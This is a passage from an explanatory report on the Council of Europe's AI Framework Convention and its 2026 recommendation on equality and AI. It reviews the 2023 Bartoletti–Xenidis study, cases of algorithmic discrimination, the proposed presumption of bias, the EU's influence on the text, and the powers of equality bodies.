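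The final treaty partly meets this criticism at national level. In the January 2023 draft, national supervisors were mainly responsible for risk assessment, but they must now oversee compliance with every obligation in the treaty. However, the explanatory report allows oversight units to sit inside government bodies, and these units may be reluctant to criticise a ministry's own system. At European level, the treaty does little to satisfy the two networks, because it leaves governments to review one another.

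Stoyanova argues that the negotiations weakened protection and that the treaty does little to clarify what human rights law requires of AI. The first draft, from June 2022, would have required public authorities to establish a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. The welfare office would have had to do both before scoring anyone. The final treaty has no such provision.

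One defence of the Convention is that a framework convention is supposed to be general. CAHAI's feasibility study noted that detailed rules might be premature, discourage states from joining and obstruct innovation. This explains the broad principles, but is a weaker defence of letting states choose how to address private companies, since a general rule could have covered those companies too.

Stoyanova also sees some value in the treaty's general wording. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties, so it could use this one's principles when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. She adds that the lack of risk categories does not necessarily make the treaty weaker than the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas from its high-risk rules, such as those that only perform a "narrow procedural task". This point would probably not help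 the welfare claimant much, because the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

Xenidis identifies gaps in the wider legal framework, including a lack of transparency, difficulties with access to justice and restrictions on collecting data. In France, campaigners who asked for details of the family benefits system received partly redacted lists of variables, and source code only for earlier versions. The treaty's right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know a system exists, and the treaty does not require a public register. Xenidis expects the AI Act to improve record-keeping.

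She also examines simpler automated systems, which can discriminate too and seem to be more common than AI in public administration. The treaty has a significant gap here. If officials had written the welfare office's score themselves as a fixed list of points, it would probably fall outside the treaty's definition of AI, even if it produced the same disparity. States may provide wider protection, but the treaty does not require them to cover such a system.

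### Ratification and follow-up

The treaty enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, eleven member states, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel had signed, but no state had ratified. The European Union's ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three required from member states. Ratifications by Canada and Israel, which were still preparing to ratify, would count in the same way, while Moldova's would count towards both.

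The treaty may change less in EU countries than it seems to, because when the EU signed, it decided to implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The treaty could make more difference in countries without comparable legislation.

After finishing the treaty text, the CAI turned to a method for assessing AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In November 2024 it adopted the result, HUDERIA, which is voluntary guidance on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA starts with an analysis of the system and its context, and also covers consulting affected people, assessing how serious and likely the harms are, and planning how to reduce them. The welfare office could use it to ask immigrant groups about past investigations before training its score. But HUDERIA does not determine whether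 a disparity is legally justified, and a state can meet its obligations with a different method.

CDNET is now responsible for the Framework Convention, but the equality committees have done the more detailed work on discrimination. Governments adopted the committees' recommendation in March 2026.

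## What did the 2023 equality study find, and what came of it?

The 2023 study, which ECRI did not commission, found that European human rights law already prohibits much of the discrimination that algorithms cause, but that victims will often be unable to detect or prove it. It proposed preventive duties for organisations that build or use algorithms, and a Committee of Ministers recommendation on equality and AI. Governments adopted that recommendation in March 2026. It includes most of the study's proposals but weakens many of them.

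### Who commissioned the study

The Committee of Ministers instructed the GEC and CDADI to contribute to work on an AI treaty and produce a study on AI and equality. Depending on the study's results, they were also to develop a more specific legal instrument with the CAI.

The two committees assigned the study to Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer at the technology company Wipro, and Raphaële Xenidis, who teaches European law at Sciences Po in Paris. Their *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2023) covers every ground of discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights but focuses on three groups: sex and gender; gender identity and sex characteristics; and race, origin, religion and language. The last two groups fall within ECRI's mandate.

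The study came out in August 2023, while the CAI was negotiating the treaty. Bartoletti and Xenidis expected the treaty to set general principles and wanted a separate recommendation to spell out what equality required. They also surveyed members and observers of the two committees. More than 80% of respondents thought AI posed risks to human rights, and 40% identified a direct risk of gender discrimination.

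### What makes algorithmic discrimination different

Software can discriminate on a larger scale than a person can. A bank employee with an unconscious bias may charge some minority applicants too much for a mortgage, but software with the same bias could overcharge every applicant with an African-sounding name. Algorithmic discrimination is also harder to challenge. People can in principle appeal against a human decision, but they may not know when software has played a part in a decision, and the company that built the software may refuse to let others examine it. Even an investigator with full access may struggle to find the cause, because bias can enter at any stage from design to use.

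In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch placed job adverts on Facebook without choosing a target audience. Facebook's system showed an advert for a truck driver to 4,864 men and 386 women, and one for an educator to 6,456 women and 258 men. An employer could therefore have kept most women from seeing a driving job without intending to.

Other systems used personal characteristics openly. A Finnish lender's statistical model marked an applicant down for being male, speaking Finnish and living in a rural area, and did not use his actual credit history. A Finnish tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. In Italy, researchers found that giving Ghana instead of Italy as a birthplace could add €1,000 to the price of car insurance. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the system treated dual nationality as a high risk factor and flagged more than 20,000 parents.

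These cases show that algorithmic discrimination happens in many sectors, but not how common it is, because Bartoletti and Xenidis collected known examples instead of drawing a representative sample.

Companies often respond by trying to remove bias from their data or results. Bartoletti and Xenidis think this can only be part of the solution. Better data can help if a system makes mistakes about a group because it was trained on too few examples. But accurate data can still reflect past injustice. If racism makes members of a minority more likely to lose their jobs, and therefore to default on loans, more data will only confirm the higher risk. Lending to them on the same terms as everyone else may not help either, because those who default will end up with even worse credit ratings.

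### Where the European Convention on Human Rights falls short

When the study appeared, 20 of the 46 member states had ratified Protocol No. 12. In the other 26, claimants could rely only on Article 14, which is limited to rights set out in the Convention itself.

Bartoletti and Xenidis warn against assuming that algorithmic discrimination will be indirect. Most legal scholars expect it to be, because developers rarely feed protected characteristics into their systems. But the Finnish case was direct discrimination, and they think other cases could be too if a system consistently disadvantages a whole group, whatever criterion it uses. The distinction matters less under the Convention, where a defendant can try to justify either kind, than under EU law, which generally allows no justification for direct discrimination.

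The Convention can also cover the use of proxies, as indirect discrimination, if a claimant can show that this strongly disadvantages a protected group. Its protection is less clear for groups that match no protected characteristic, such as users of a particular web browser. Article 14 protects any "other status", and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to profession and place of residence. But Bartoletti and Xenidis expect many of these new groups to remain unprotected, even if their members are systematically worse off.

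Intersectional discrimination is another weak point. A credit company refused a German woman, who learned that the reason seemed to be the combination of her age and gender, apparently because of a stereotype that women around 40 are often divorced and have less money. Comparing all women with all men might not reveal such discrimination. The Court dealt with intersectional discrimination implicitly in *B.S. v. Spain* (2012) but, according to the study, failed to recognise it in *S.A.S. v. France* (2014) and *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017).

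Proof is still the most serious obstacle. The burden of proof shifts to the defendant once a claimant has made an initial case, but a rejected bank customer who cannot see how others were treated may be unable to make one. If the customer does, judges still have to decide whether the system's aims justify its effects, which may mean weighing accuracy against competing measures of fairness. Bartoletti and Xenidis cite research suggesting that courts may be too lenient when they cannot understand a system. It is also unclear whether the company that built the system or the organisation that used it should be liable.

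### A presumption of bias

Their main legal proposal is a response to the problem of proof. Bias is so likely when nobody guards against it, they argue, that an organisation which takes no precautions is negligent. Courts should therefore provisionally presume that its system is biased. For a bank that turns down a loan applicant, this would work as follows:

1. The applicant claims discrimination, and the bank cannot show that it took meaningful precautions, such as an impact assessment, an audit or certification.
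2. The court presumes that the system is biased, which shifts the burden of proof to the bank.
3. The bank has to show that the system complies with discrimination law.

The presumption covers only bias, because not all bias is unlawful. It would also make judges' work easier, since they could assess the bank's precautions instead of choosing between fairness measures.

The proposal would work best against careless organisations. If the bank had commissioned an audit, the presumption might not arise, and the applicant would be no better off than without the proposal. Even a superficial audit could be enough, because there are no uniform standards for auditing, as Bartoletti and Xenidis acknowledge. They also think it impossible to check for every bias. Public supervision would partly make up for this. For example, equality bodies could submit test applications from fictional majority and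 minority customers and compare the results without the bank's co-operation.

### Positive action and the study's use of ECRI's work

Bartoletti and Xenidis also ask how AI could promote equality. They propose, in part, positive action, which is the use of measures that support a disadvantaged group, such as training programmes or flexible quotas. The Convention allows such measures but does not generally require them, though it sometimes obliges states to take active steps against discrimination. They argue that states should act on this duty by preventing bias, diversifying the AI workforce and investing in systems that serve neglected groups. They suggest, among other things, software that detects discriminatory language in job adverts, translation tools for minority languages, and a requirement that women hold at least half of the top positions in the technology sector.

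Bartoletti and Xenidis list Spain's VioGén software, which assesses the risk that women face from violent partners, among the ways AI can promote equality. But they also report cases in which low risk scores led to too little protection, with tragic consequences.

The study draws on ECRI most heavily in this part. It cites General Policy Recommendation No. 7 (2002), in which ECRI supports temporary special measures for disadvantaged groups and says public bodies should make contracts, loans and grants conditional on respect for equality duties. Bartoletti and Xenidis think this could support a duty on public authorities to promote equality when they use AI, although ECRI's guidance cannot create such a duty by itself. They also take a definition of intersectional discrimination from General Policy Recommendation No. 14, and cite No. 15 on detecting hate speech. They build on the 2018 study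 too, but describe it as commissioned by the Council of Europe, without naming ECRI. They therefore took mostly general equality principles from ECRI, rather than analysis of AI.

### How the committees drafted the recommendation

The GEC and CDADI endorsed the study in 2023, and their joint committee, GEC/ADI-AI, began work on the recommendation. Its 14 voting members were four government representatives from each parent committee and six independent experts. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) sets out this membership and confirms that the recommendation is based on the study. ECRI had no voting seat of its own but attended the committee's meetings in February and September 2024. A public consultation followed in March and April 2025.

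The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation on 4 March 2026. Its decision, which the Council of Europe published under the heading *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026), only "took note" of the explanatory memorandum. The memorandum can therefore help readers interpret the recommendation, but governments did not adopt it.

### What the recommendation asks of states

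The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026) contains 39 paragraphs of principles and guidance. It is not binding, but it recommends that governments review their progress "at regular intervals" and report to the Committee of Ministers.

The recommendation names many of the grounds of discrimination that negotiators had removed from the treaty by December 2023, including gender identity. It adds others, such as migrant or refugee status, and mentions intersectional and proxy discrimination. Governments were thus willing to name these forms of discrimination in guidance after leaving them out of the binding treaty.

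Paragraphs 15 to 19 cover transparency. States should require providers and deployers (the organisations that supply and use AI systems) to keep records and explain to affected people what role AI played in a decision. They should also make the decision criteria and information about training data available to the authorities and, where appropriate, to affected people. States should at least consider creating public registers of systems that significantly affect human rights and giving equality bodies the right to obtain information and test systems.

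Under paragraph 20, which covers prevention, states should introduce or maintain human rights impact assessments that specifically consider equality, both before a system is first used and repeatedly afterwards. They should also start developing standards for discrimination audits, which would help address superficial audits, but they need only "strongly encourage" organisations to carry them out. Providers or deployers should record their precautions so that victims and equality bodies can obtain the records, particularly for court cases.

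Paragraph 25 keeps a weaker version of the presumption of bias. States should apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof where a claimant alleges that nobody took precautions. A state whose courts already shift the burden once a claimant makes an initial case could decide that it has done enough, which would leave the loan applicant no better off.

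| Proposal in the 2023 study | Recommendation of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory equality impact assessments | Assessments of human rights, including equality |
| Assessment results could decide whether a system may be sold | No equivalent; states should consider certification |
| Deployers publish statistics on effects on protected groups | No equivalent; some data for authorities and affected people |
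| Presumption of bias where nobody took precautions | Existing rules, or consider new ones |
| AI companies must have an equality strategy | States encourage companies to promote equality |
| Quotas and hiring targets for women | States encourage gender balance |

The recommendation arguably goes further than the study on liability. Bartoletti and Xenidis based their proposal on negligence, whereas paragraph 24 mentions strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove fault. But states only "may assess the possibility" of introducing it. Under paragraph 27, states should assess, where relevant, whether discriminatory uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. This resembles the treaty more than the study, and again leaves the decision to each state.

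Paragraph 39 contains an exception, much like the treaty's, for activities that directly concern national security. Law enforcement and migration remain among the sectors that need particular attention, so the exception should not cover ordinary policing.

### Powers of equality bodies

Paragraphs 33 to 37 are about the institutions ECRI works with most closely. The EU's 2024 rules for equality bodies build on ECRI's General Policy Recommendation No. 2, so they offer an indirect comparison with its approach. Bartoletti and Xenidis described the main powers in those rules when they were still proposals:

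- **Investigation.** The EU proposals would have expanded equality bodies' investigative powers. The recommendation only asks states to consider letting them conduct enquiries.
- **Court cases.** The proposals would have let equality bodies act in court. The recommendation says they should, where appropriate, be able to sue on behalf of victims or in their own name, support victims' cases and submit observations.
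- **Decisions.** The proposals provided for opinions or binding decisions. Under the recommendation, states "may" let equality bodies decide complaints.

The recommendation also says equality bodies could identify uses of AI that may need a ban. It says states should arrange for these bodies to co-operate with any official schemes for testing new technology, give them enough money, staff and technical resources, and consult them regularly on new laws.

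The similarities suggest a shared idea of what equality bodies are for, but they are weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from ECRI, because the recommendation never mentions ECRI or its guidance. The recommendation is also more cautious than the panel at ECRI's October 2025 seminar, which wanted equality bodies to have such powers outright.

### The EU's conditions

The EU has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but its 27 members hold most of the seats. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed that they support the recommendation only if it did not go beyond the AI Act. The Commission objected to an "open-ended restriction" on the use of AI, new duties on companies to promote equality, and "uniform standards" in the paragraph on assessments and audits. It also wanted the list of sensitive sectors either to match the Act's high-risk areas or to come with only flexible measures,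 such as monitoring.

The final text closely matches these demands. States should "encourage" companies to promote equality "where appropriate", and the word "uniform" does not appear. States should monitor AI in media, advertising, sport and culture, and act where appropriate, but should do more in areas such as employment and welfare. Other participants may have wanted some of the same changes, but the EU probably helped to weaken the text.

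By November the EU had gone from asking for amendments to opposing further ones. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) said member states should not object to the October draft, as long as nobody added measures that conflicted with the AI Act or went beyond it. It also described the recommendation as seeking coherence with the treaty's scope. The recommendation does not define AI, so it may not cover simple scoring systems with fixed rules, which the treaty probably doesn't cover either. The 2023 study used a broader definition that included rule-based systems.

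Two governments did not support the EU decision, according to statements the Council of the European Union circulated. Bulgaria abstained because its Constitutional Court understands sex only in a biological sense. It said it would interpret the recommendation's references to gender accordingly. Hungary disagreed with the decision and also said it interprets "gender" as sex.

Hungary's main objections were legal. The EU had justified taking a joint position by arguing that the recommendation could decisively influence EU law. Hungary questioned how the recommendation could do so if it was not allowed to go beyond the AI Act. The Commission answered that, under the Act, those who write technical standards and codes of practice must take international standards or approaches into account. Hungary also argued that the EU should have used its powers over discrimination, not those over the internal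 market. Both statements concerned the EU's position, and the Committee of Ministers' decision of March 2026 records no national objections.

### Guidelines and implementation

In January 2026, shortly before governments adopted the recommendation, the Council of Europe published guidelines on AI for equality bodies and other national human rights institutions. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators*, the guidelines explain how these institutions can use the EU's AI Act against discrimination, including by monitoring prohibited practices such as social scoring. Because they focus on EU law, they are less useful in the Council's 19 member states outside the EU.

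In September, the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announced a more practical tool, a step-by-step method for identifying the algorithm involved in a case, gathering information about it, assessing it legally and technically, and finding a remedy. Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou wrote it as part of a two-year, EU co-funded project with equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal. An equality body without the power to demand information could still struggle to learn enough about the algorithm.

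CDADI and the GEC will compile promising practices or develop tools, or both, to help states apply the recommendation during CDADI's 2024–2027 mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*.
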